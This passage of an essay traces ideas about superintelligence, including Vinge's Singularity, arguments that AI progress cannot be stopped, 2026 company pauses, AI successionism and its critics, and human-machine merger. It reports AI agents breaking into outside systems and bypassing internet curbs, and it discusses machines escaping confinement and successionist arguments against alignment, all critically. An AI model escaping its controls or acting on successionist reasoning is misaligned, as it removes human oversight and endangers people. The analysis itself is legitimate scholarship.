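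This advice is in some tension with his belief that people cannot see past the Singularity. In "Singular Visionary", a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he called everything beyond that point "completely unknowable". But in the same interview he suggested that the Singularity might explain why astronomers have found no other intelligent life, since other civilisations may have become too weird for anyone to interact with. This is itself a guess about what such minds are like. In the 1993 paper he was more careful and wrote that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

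### What might become of people

Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a tool for people, just as humans are not tools for "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". His criticism is fair to the 1965 paragraph he quoted, though Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race as early as 1959.

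The comparison with animals gives reason to doubt that a machine will serve people simply because people made it, but it is weaker support for the claim that the machine cannot serve them. Rabbits had no part in shaping human motives, whereas the builders of the first superhuman machine would have some influence over its goals. Good's condition that the machine be docile depends on this influence. Vinge thought that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would work, because a much faster mind would find a way out of confinement and competition would favour machines with looser rules.

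Vinge expected the posthuman era to be "pretty bad" if people could neither prevent nor confine such minds. Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought another might be more frightening, again reasoning from how people treat animals. Larger minds would still need components with roughly human abilities to run devices or do the lower-level work of their own thinking. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, yet they could be the nearest thing left to humanity.

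Defining existential risk as human extinction alone would miss much of what is bad about this future, since millions of minds somewhat like ours would survive in it. Unlike the old mankind in Bernal's human zoo, which is managed but keeps its own life, Vinge's components exist only to be useful.

Vinge also imagined a much happier outcome if built-in rules did work. He pictured a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, able to satisfy every safe wish and still keep 99.9% of its time for itself. People would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". He added that one of his wishes might be to become one of these gods.

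Vinge found a small reason for hope in an idea he remembered from Good, though he could never find the source. He paraphrased Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and called it wonderful and paradoxical, since it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. He thought that if people managed to follow the rule, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is. But a person who treats animals well shows that power and kindness can go together in one evolved species, which is rather weak evidence about machines.

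### Intelligence amplification

Vinge preferred that humans become their own successors. People who chose not to change would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Bernal had imagined a majority that felt free while others ruled it, and Vinge's unaltered people might even believe they were the rulers.

Vinge saw intelligence amplification as the way to this outcome. He counted ordinary computer networks and interfaces as amplification, and thought that most people building them did not recognise them as such. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be much easier than AI because "the hardest development problems have already been solved" in humans, so engineers could improve a working mind without first understanding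 what a mind is.

Vinge's suggestions for research were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, artists to work with machines, and designers to let people use networks without having to sit in one place. He wanted users to guide decision-support programs as well as be guided by them. He also wanted groups connected by computers to become more effective than their members, and thought such a group could be treated as a single "combination organism". He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. His more radical proposals were experiments on animal embryos whose brains would grow around electronic connections, and the brain implants that companies later took up.

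When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he found that Good had already proposed chess teams of humans and computers. Good also thought a partnership between people and machines might be a step towards the ultraintelligent machine. In that case, intelligence amplification would be a stage on the way to a separate machine mind rather than an alternative to it. Something similar happens when researchers use the extra ability they gain from AI assistants to build more capable AI that depends less on human researchers.

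Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI, but by the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also worried that if a political body used software to run its meetings, the software would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

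Evolution gave people their readiness to fight, but also their affection for children, friends and sometimes strangers, and a newly designed mind would start with neither. Vinge wrote only that such a mind "might possibly" be more benign. Still, his doubt about amplified humans weakens the case for joining with machines to stay safe, because amplified humans could dominate everyone else even if no machine rebelled.

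Vinge also worried about what would remain of the person. He argued that a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. It would have to keep growing, but once it had grown enough, it might look back and feel little kinship with the soul it had originally been. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit each problem. It would then be unclear where one self ended and another began.

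Vinge admitted that from one angle his best outcome was a lot like his worst. He wanted humans to be their own successors, but a successor might be connected to the original human only by a long series of small changes, as a modern person is to a distant ancestor. He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought was based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. He still hoped that some kind of ethics would apply, perhaps with rules that distinguished self from others by how much information passed between them.

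That conclusion goes further than his argument supports. If selves can merge, questions about promises, punishment and ownership become very difficult. But the suffering of a mind that exists only to process signals would still be bad, even if no one could say exactly where that mind ended.

### The argument that it cannot be stopped

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

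In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, compare Vinge's texts from 1983 and 1993. They write that in 1983 Vinge asserted that the Singularity was more certain than the technical process that would lead to it, which he said could not yet be predicted but was "not important". In 1993 he supported the claim with accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and a new element, the human desire for competitive advantage. Fisher and Severini argue that these set the pattern for most later arguments that AI is bound to transform the world.

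A trend alone is weak evidence that an outcome is inevitable. Fisher and Severini give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a general law of acceleration. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that no one could be certain of a forecast like Vinge's without knowing that intelligence without biology is possible, that very long historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They contrast Vinge with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated the same future as likely but not guaranteed.

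Some accounts make Vinge sound slightly more certain than he was. He discussed at some length how the Singularity might turn out to be impossible, but claimed that if it was possible, people could not prevent it. This is a claim about politics, and neither a slowdown in chip progress nor a philosophical proof about machine minds would refute it.

The politics resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a more powerful AI system. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

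| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is therefore better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. With these numbers, Vinge is right that a ban in one country only puts that country behind.

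But an international agreement can change these payoffs. If inspectors catch violators often enough, and the penalty is large enough, that the expected penalty for building exceeds 1 point, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Vinge did not consider whether anyone could enforce such an agreement. His argument is strong against a ban by one country but much weaker against a ban that all the main countries can verify.

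The payoffs would also change if both governments were certain that any superhuman machine would destroy everyone, including its builders. Building would then leave both with 0, and neither would have a reason to build while the other held back. For a race to occur, at least one government must doubt the danger or believe it can control the machine.

Vinge's argument is stronger as a claim about many small steps. Each advance in automation is useful in itself, and nobody knows which one will go too far. A government could fear where the process ends and still approve the next step, because that step looks safe and a rival would benefit from taking it. To resist this pressure, countries would need to agree on where to stop before they reached that point.

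Fisher and Severini add that people who are convinced that someone will build human-level AI have a strong reason to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. They think recognising how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more room to choose.

This probably describes part of the race, but competition does not depend on the belief. A company will automate its customers' work for the revenue even if its managers have never heard of the Singularity. Doubt may not calm a military rivalry either, because a government that sees only a one-in-five chance of a decisive weapon may still refuse to let its rival be the only one to try. Persuading people that the outcome is uncertain could therefore slow the race without ending it.

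Vinge left more room for choice than his most quoted sentence suggests. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions. In 2003 he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much easier to plan for. He considered the most nightmarish case to be an arms race between two states, who might surrender all human judgement to destructive goals in the race's final hours. On this view, a delay that turned a hard takeoff into a soft one would be very valuable, even if the Singularity still happened.

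### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Many people who build AI now accept Vinge's premise about competition but reject the conclusion that nothing can be done. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

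The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they did not ask for a stop or even a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same terms. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, went further, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence and gathering over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. Vinge's argument applies directly to a moratorium that only some countries observe, but much less to international control over the speed of development.

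The letter is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but it is no evidence that coordination will succeed. According to the letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to coordinate. Nobody has yet built the inspection system that would make holding back the better choice in the table.

Governments can at least delay the release of a model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide the release into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in the model. Competition did not prevent either intervention. But restricting access to a finished model is easier than stopping a company from developing the next one, and rules for American companies do not apply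 to their foreign rivals.

The companies also stopped some of their own development after their AI agents got into outside computer systems. OpenAI describes in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) how it paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

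These pauses are weaker evidence against Vinge's actual claim than against a cruder version in which no competitor ever dares to stop. A company has selfish reasons to stop training a system it cannot control, since customers and courts may hold it responsible for the damage. The companies also intended to resume once they had repaired their safeguards. A lasting limit would require companies to give up capabilities they believe they can control, and none did so.

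Amodei tried to go beyond such repairs in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September. The ANI news agency's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) lists his three proposals: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The evaluators are the only proposal Anthropic committed to adopting without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match this. Evaluators do little to reduce a company's lead. The proposals that would slow progress depend on rivals and governments, as one would expect from Vinge's argument.

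On 29 September President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. His vow makes a slowdown less likely and gives other countries a reason to keep going. But it doesn't confirm Vinge's boldest claim, that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. Trump is not acting out of deadly fear, and nobody yet knows what governments would do if they all were.

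## Machines as humanity's heirs, from Moravec to the AI successionists

Vinge believed nobody could stop the Singularity, and he hoped improved humans would prevail. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected minds greater than ours, but he was content for them to be machines because he thought of such machines as humanity's children. His position is an early form of AI successionism, the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans then cease to exist. Its supporters hope for much of what others fear as loss of control.

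### Moravec's mind children and de Garis's war

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the earliest living things were clay crystals that copied their own patterns, and that carbon-based molecules first helped these crystals and later displaced them. Moravec thought something similar was about to happen to humans. People pass on much of what they know through culture instead of genes, and once machines could maintain and extend that culture by themselves, it would no longer need human bodies. He also described how people might join the machines by moving their minds into computers, but his forecast did not depend on anyone doing so.

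In his later book *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, about a decade apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally, around 2040, a human. He expected companies run by robots to outcompete those run by people, and people to retire on the taxes they levied on the robot companies. The idea that machines would eventually take over did not alarm him, because he saw them as "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit quotes the passage in his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which examines why such views spread.

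The retirement plan is fragile. A tax works because the state can force companies to pay it, but Moravec's robots would become far more capable than the people taxing them. Human comfort would then depend on the robots' willingness to keep obeying human law, so even this friendly version of the inheritance needs something like alignment, at least for as long as the retirement lasts.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to go to war over whether to build machines that would surpass them. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and imagined them trillions of times as capable as humans. He predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who would see building artilects as an almost religious duty, and Terrans, who would forbid it because artilects might exterminate us. The Terrans would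 have to attack before the machines became too clever to defeat, and the Cosmists would prepare for this. De Garis extrapolated from the rising death tolls of past wars and concluded that a war late in the twenty-first century would kill billions, but he still counted himself a Cosmist.

The projection is weak, because the deadliest war in history ended in 1945 and no later war has come close to its death toll. But de Garis recognised that many people would refuse to be replaced, and might refuse violently. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes a growing backlash against AI that ranges from political organising to sporadic violence, which is still far from a war between armies.

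### From a birthday party to a symposium

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a speciesist, a term modeled on "racist" for someone who gives a being's interests less weight because it belongs to another species. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

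Musk told the story again on a podcast in December 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he claimed that the disagreement had moved him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had large computing and financial resources and many of the leading specialists. The accounts of what Page said come from other people's memories, and Musk was his opponent in the argument. If Musk is right about his own motives, a dispute about succession helped start one of today's leading AI companies.

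Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, has publicly defended succession. He asked why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. A *Wall Street Journal* writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his answer by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

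The philosopher Nick Land had developed a bleaker vision in the 1990s, in which capitalism would build an artificial superintelligence and cause human extinction along the way. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, presents Land's vision as an attack on human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Lê argues that Land's ideas differ radically from those of most self-described accelerationists today.

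The best-known group among them is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, known on X as "Based Beff Jezos", founded it in 2022. He describes it as a "meta-religion" with faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile.

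Such gestures don't make someone a successionist. Andreessen writes in his manifesto, which Kulveit quotes, that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Many supporters of e/acc may simply want faster progress and fewer rules.

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further and have forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine.

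The audience disagreed about what should happen to people. Some were transhumanists who wanted an improved version of humanity to continue. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, since AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library also preserves human writing without continuing human life.

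Samuel considers the movement highly influential and notes that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since the former congressman Brad Carson also came and argued that AI should remain a tool. As Qureshi summarises it, Sun's account of the industry includes the wish to build a worthy successor, optimism about humanity's future, a belief that technology determines history, and fear of ending up in a permanent underclass.

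### Musk's biological bootloader

Musk, once Page's opponent, has gradually changed how he talks about the same prospect. His favourite comparison is of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's operating system. Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* that a bootloader is not necessarily deleted afterwards, but it has no more work to do.

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that, unfortunately, this was increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he repeated the forecast, but didn't say he hoped it was wrong or call it unfortunate. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

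Davis interprets the 2025 post as a sign that Musk had given up. She traces his worry to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, which Musk had not considered.

Mother Jones takes the October post to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. That goes beyond what Musk wrote. He described what would count as success for a bootloader and did not mention whether people would survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he continued to warn about AI's risks.

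His other remarks suggest resignation more than a wish for extinction. Later in October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, so he hoped AI would be nice to us. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he also wanted people to publish more hopeful stories about AI, because AI systems learn from what is online. In December he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

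Musk's forecast has changed little since 2014, but he has mostly stopped treating it as bad news. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports his argument that nobody should press a button to stop AI, even if one existed. He expected that people might lose control within ten years and be to AI roughly what chimpanzees are to people, but he thought the most likely result was extraordinary abundance for everyone.

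### Evolution as a guide

Page's phrase "natural and desirable" joins two claims that need separate support. Verdon tries to connect them with physics. His notes on e/acc, which Kulveit quotes, start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more energy and releases it as heat. Verdon infers that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. A machine civilisation spread across many stars would capture far more free energy than life on Earth does. E/acc aims to help this process along.

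Even if the physics is right, it only describes what is likely to happen. Verdon's conclusion that people ought to help it happen also requires the premise that whatever the universe favours is good. Nobody accepts this premise in daily life. People repair buildings even though physics favours their decay, and the fact that a forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does is no reason to start one.

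The argument also makes it hard to explain why anyone needs to act. If the universe favours the outcome exponentially, it should arrive without a movement to promote it. But if people can prevent it, they have to decide whether they want it, and the trend doesn't settle that question.

Kulveit adds that anyone who claims to understand the arc of history deserves immediate suspicion, because every genocidal ideology has made the same claim. This is a good reason for caution but does not refute the argument, since campaigners against slavery also believed that history was moving in their direction. They had other reasons to think slavery wrong, and successionists likewise need reasons to think succession good that do not depend on where history is heading.

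A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agrees that people should distrust any formula that gives the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas, but says a successionist doesn't need a formula. Someone might come to admire a future AI model for its compassion, intelligence and poetry, and think the world would be better with such minds in our place.

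### Whether machines would be worth more

Faggella's case rests on this kind of comparison. If happiness and understanding matter wherever they occur, a galaxy full of happy machines contains more of what matters than one planet of people. Ignoring the machines because they run on silicon would be the prejudice Page accused Musk of. Many opponents of succession already accept that a being's body does not determine its moral worth, so they cannot dismiss the argument just because machines are not human.

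But the comparison leaves out a future in which humans and machines both exist. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars. If machines settled all of them except the Sun, they would give up at most a hundred-billionth of the stars, and humanity could keep its home. So even if machine lives were as valuable as Faggella hopes, that would be a reason to create them but hardly any reason to accept human extinction.

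If successionists rely on machines being superior, they also have yet to show that superiority justifies replacing humans. Superiority may help decide whom to rescue first in an emergency, but it does not entitle the superior being to everything the inferior one has. Faggella imagines minds that stand above humans as humans stand above rodents. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, yet few would approve of exterminating every rodent to make room for more people.

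Samuel objects in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. This challenges Faggella's habit of judging humanity from a cosmic standpoint that nobody occupies. But a conscious machine would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it, so the objection does not show that machine experience is worthless. It works better as a defence of human partiality. People may care especially about their own kind, as parents do about their children, without believing that other kinds have no value.

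Futurism accuses successionists of inconsistency for treating humans as expendable while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. A successionist can answer that consciousness is what matters and that humans are only one kind of conscious being. This answer is consistent, but it makes the case for succession depend on whether the successors are conscious.

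Nobody has established that machine successors would be conscious. Alexander describes a lucky case in which consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, so anything clever enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. In his unlucky case, only a small subset of useful processing produces consciousness, and machines could replace humanity and leave nobody to experience anything. He notes that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves, which present AI systems lack. This is slight evidence, since brain waves might accompany consciousness in animals without being necessary for it elsewhere.

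Alexander illustrates the stakes with two stories. In one, AIs resemble friendly robots from fiction, live beside people for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they have politics, philosophy and a strange but beautiful art. In the other, a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is unconscious and does science only when this helps it make more paperclips. A more capable intelligence succeeds us in both stories, so being more capable does not make a successor worthy.

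He also asks whether AIs would be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Whether AIs would make art may be equally uncertain. Any ambitious system has a reason to study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work. Optimising single-mindedly for one goal could remove it.

These uncertainties matter greatly because extinction is irreversible. Kulveit argues that people understand consciousness and value so poorly that they might destroy things they don't yet know to be precious. If people wait, they can still welcome machines that turn out to be conscious, but nobody will be left to correct the mistake if people step aside for machines that turn out not to be.

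### Children and heirs

Moravec and Sutton appeal to a more familiar kind of succession, in which parents raise children, lose control of them and eventually leave them the world. According to Slashdot, Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Kulveit quotes him arguing that we guide and teach children but let them grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different.

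The comparison does show that if AI systems can suffer or have interests, their makers would owe them more than people owe their tools. It would then be troubling to create them only to serve us, and to switch them off whenever they displeased us.

However, the comparison with parents and children supports much less than the replacement of humanity. Children normally inherit after their parents die of age or illness. A child who kills his parents to inherit early is a murderer, no matter how talented he is. Adult children also remain under the control of courts and police, who can restrain a violent adult even when his parents no longer can. Sutton's question about the button, by contrast, was whether anyone should be able to stop an AI.

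Human children also inherit much of their parents' nature. Evolution has prepared them for affection, fear and sympathy before anyone teaches them anything, and other people will recognise most of what they want. A developer has to train such dispositions into an AI, and may fail without noticing. Moravec's description of machines made in our image holds only if that training has worked.

Succession by AI also differs from ordinary inheritance because it could end the line of human parents and children. Kulveit notes that most people want their children to inherit the future. Anyone who tells them that AI will be their child instead is asking them to give up that wish for their human children.

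### If nobody can stop it

Some people defend succession by arguing that resistance is futile. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil maintain that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to begin it. Their argument resembles Vinge's claim about competition but adds a recommendation.

In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes how competition could produce the result without anybody wanting it. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can, even people with AI assistance. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a powerful incentive to step back. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's.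 Ball does not welcome this. He believes many people in the AI industry quietly assume that human primacy will end, and he wants a better vision of how institutions could work.

His mechanism is plausible, but owners can withdraw from management only if the law lets machines sign contracts and control property for them. Governments could require humans to make some decisions, although a country that did so alone might fall behind, which is the problem Vinge identified.

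Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Everyone dies, but people still value medicine that postpones death or makes it less painful. If AI is certain to become more powerful than people, it still matters whether this takes ten years or two hundred, and whether the machines treat people kindly.

The futility argument also conflicts with the hope for a worthy successor. If competition decides which machines prevail, the best competitors will win, and they need not be conscious, happy or wise. Kulveit distinguishes a considered decision by a wiser humanity from a "handover to moloch", where Moloch stands for destructive competition that nobody controls. Successionists who care about worthiness should be alarmed by a race, because it leaves little time to assess the successors.

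### The people machines would replace

Alexander proposes a test that sets aside doubts about consciousness. Suppose astronomers detect an alien fleet whose crews plan to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have individual hopes and dreams. If humans found a way to defeat the aliens, should they use it? Alexander bets that even Page would side with humanity. He compares the charge of speciesism to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

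Alexander thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and that aliens who would violate them are less superior than they believe. This is a convincing answer to replacement by force, but it applies less well to a gentler ending, such as one in his own optimistic story, in which people die out because they prefer robot companions to human relationships. No one in that story violates anyone's right to life, but many people would still regard the outcome as a great loss.

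The essay *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted for the AI companies' project of replacing people with machines, and that people would not vote for it if they could. It says a legitimate process would first ask whether to build such AI at all, whereas companies ask the public only how it should behave. The essay criticizes the whole industry, and Amodei denies that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. But its argument about consent applies even more strongly to anyone who would accept human extinction.

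Even a vote would not justify human extinction, because a majority has no right to decide that the minority should die. Kulveit also argues that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for everyone who might come later. A successionist might reply that unborn machine minds have a stake too, but neither they nor future people can be robbed of a life they are already living, as humans today can.

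Opponents of succession don't have to keep humanity exactly as it is. Samuel criticises the view she finds in Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, that people should use technology to treat disease but not to augment the species. She argues that humans have always changed, from the farming diet that reshaped their jaws to the algorithms that now shape their attention. People can keep deciding what they become if they choose gradual changes over many generations, but not if their successors displace them.

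### Why the idea appeals to AI developers

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay mainly explains its appeal. He argues that many developers know the arguments that AI could end human control, yet work to make it more capable anyway. Because they also want to think of themselves as good, they experience cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history.

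Kulveit identifies other sources of tension, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and long experience of technology usually making life better. People can relieve this tension in less extreme ways, such as by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. He expects these responses to be more common than successionism.

Kulveit also suggests that AI systems could spread the idea. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and attention, and people may then copy and promote them. Companies work against this because they want their products to seem harmless. He considers the overall effect unclear.

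This explanation is plausible for some developers, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to show how many it fits. It also cannot show that successionism is false. A similar explanation could be given for people who fear AI, who may enjoy believing they have seen a danger others have missed. A comforting belief deserves extra scrutiny, but the arguments for it still have to be judged on their merits.

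### Loss of control as success

A successionist's plan includes loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but a comparison of four futures shows that loss of control alone is not enough to achieve it.

| Future | Do people control AI? | Do people survive? | Likely verdict of a worthy-successor advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI serves people indefinitely | Yes | Yes | A wasted opportunity |
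| Conscious machines settle the galaxy and people keep the Earth | No | Yes | Success |
| Conscious machines settle the galaxy and people die out | No | No | Still a success |
| An unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips | No | No | Failure |

People who worry about loss of control reject the last three futures, while Faggella's supporters reject the first and the last. Both sides therefore fear the last one, the paperclip machine. Verdon's principle makes even this agreement uncertain, because a machine that consumed whole stars to make paperclips would capture a great deal of energy.

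Succession also differs from handover, in which people deliberately give power to AI they believe to be aligned. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that plan in *Being Against Handoverism*. Supporters of handover expect people to benefit, whereas a successionist can approve of a future without people.

Some successionists go further and reject alignment. Samuel reports in Vox that they think it would be wrong to hold AIs down or align them with human values if AIs could become our moral superiors. The argument has some merit. If people in 1700 had been able to fix the values of all later generations, they might have made slavery permanent. An AI bound forever to the values of the 2020s could preserve mistakes we have not yet recognised.

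That is a good argument against fixing today's opinions in place, but a poor one against shaping an AI's values at all. Developers cannot leave an AI to choose its values from nothing, because every choice of data and rewards influences what it will pursue. If they don't aim for compassion or curiosity, commercial pressure and accident will influence the result instead. To improve its moral views, a mind must start with some concern for getting them right.

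Alignment can mean that an AI obeys its makers or that it pursues what is good for people, and a successionist can reject both goals. But a worthy successor would still need to care about something worthwhile, and its makers would need to know that it did. Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate. He thinks such an AI will not appear by default, so even people who want machines to inherit the world have reason to want that work done first.

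## Merging with machines, from Kurzweil to brain-implant companies

Merger means joining human minds with machine intelligence, through implants, uploading or both. Its supporters hope to avoid choosing between humanity and its successors, because humans would become part of whatever comes next. Vinge had hoped that amplified humans would be their own successors, and Ray Kurzweil forecast that this would happen and gave dates. Elon Musk and Sam Altman later described merger as a way to survive superintelligence, and each helped found a company to connect brains with computers.

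### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that any one technical method follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as the method approaches its limits. By then engineers have found another method, which begins its own S-curve from a higher starting point. Fisher and Severini quote his later phrase for this succession, a "cascade of S-curves". Over a long period, the cascade looks like one exponential curve.

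Kurzweil's main example was computing. Engineers had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits, and the computing power a dollar could buy had risen throughout. He expected transistors to become too small to shrink further by 2019, after which three-dimensional circuits would take over.

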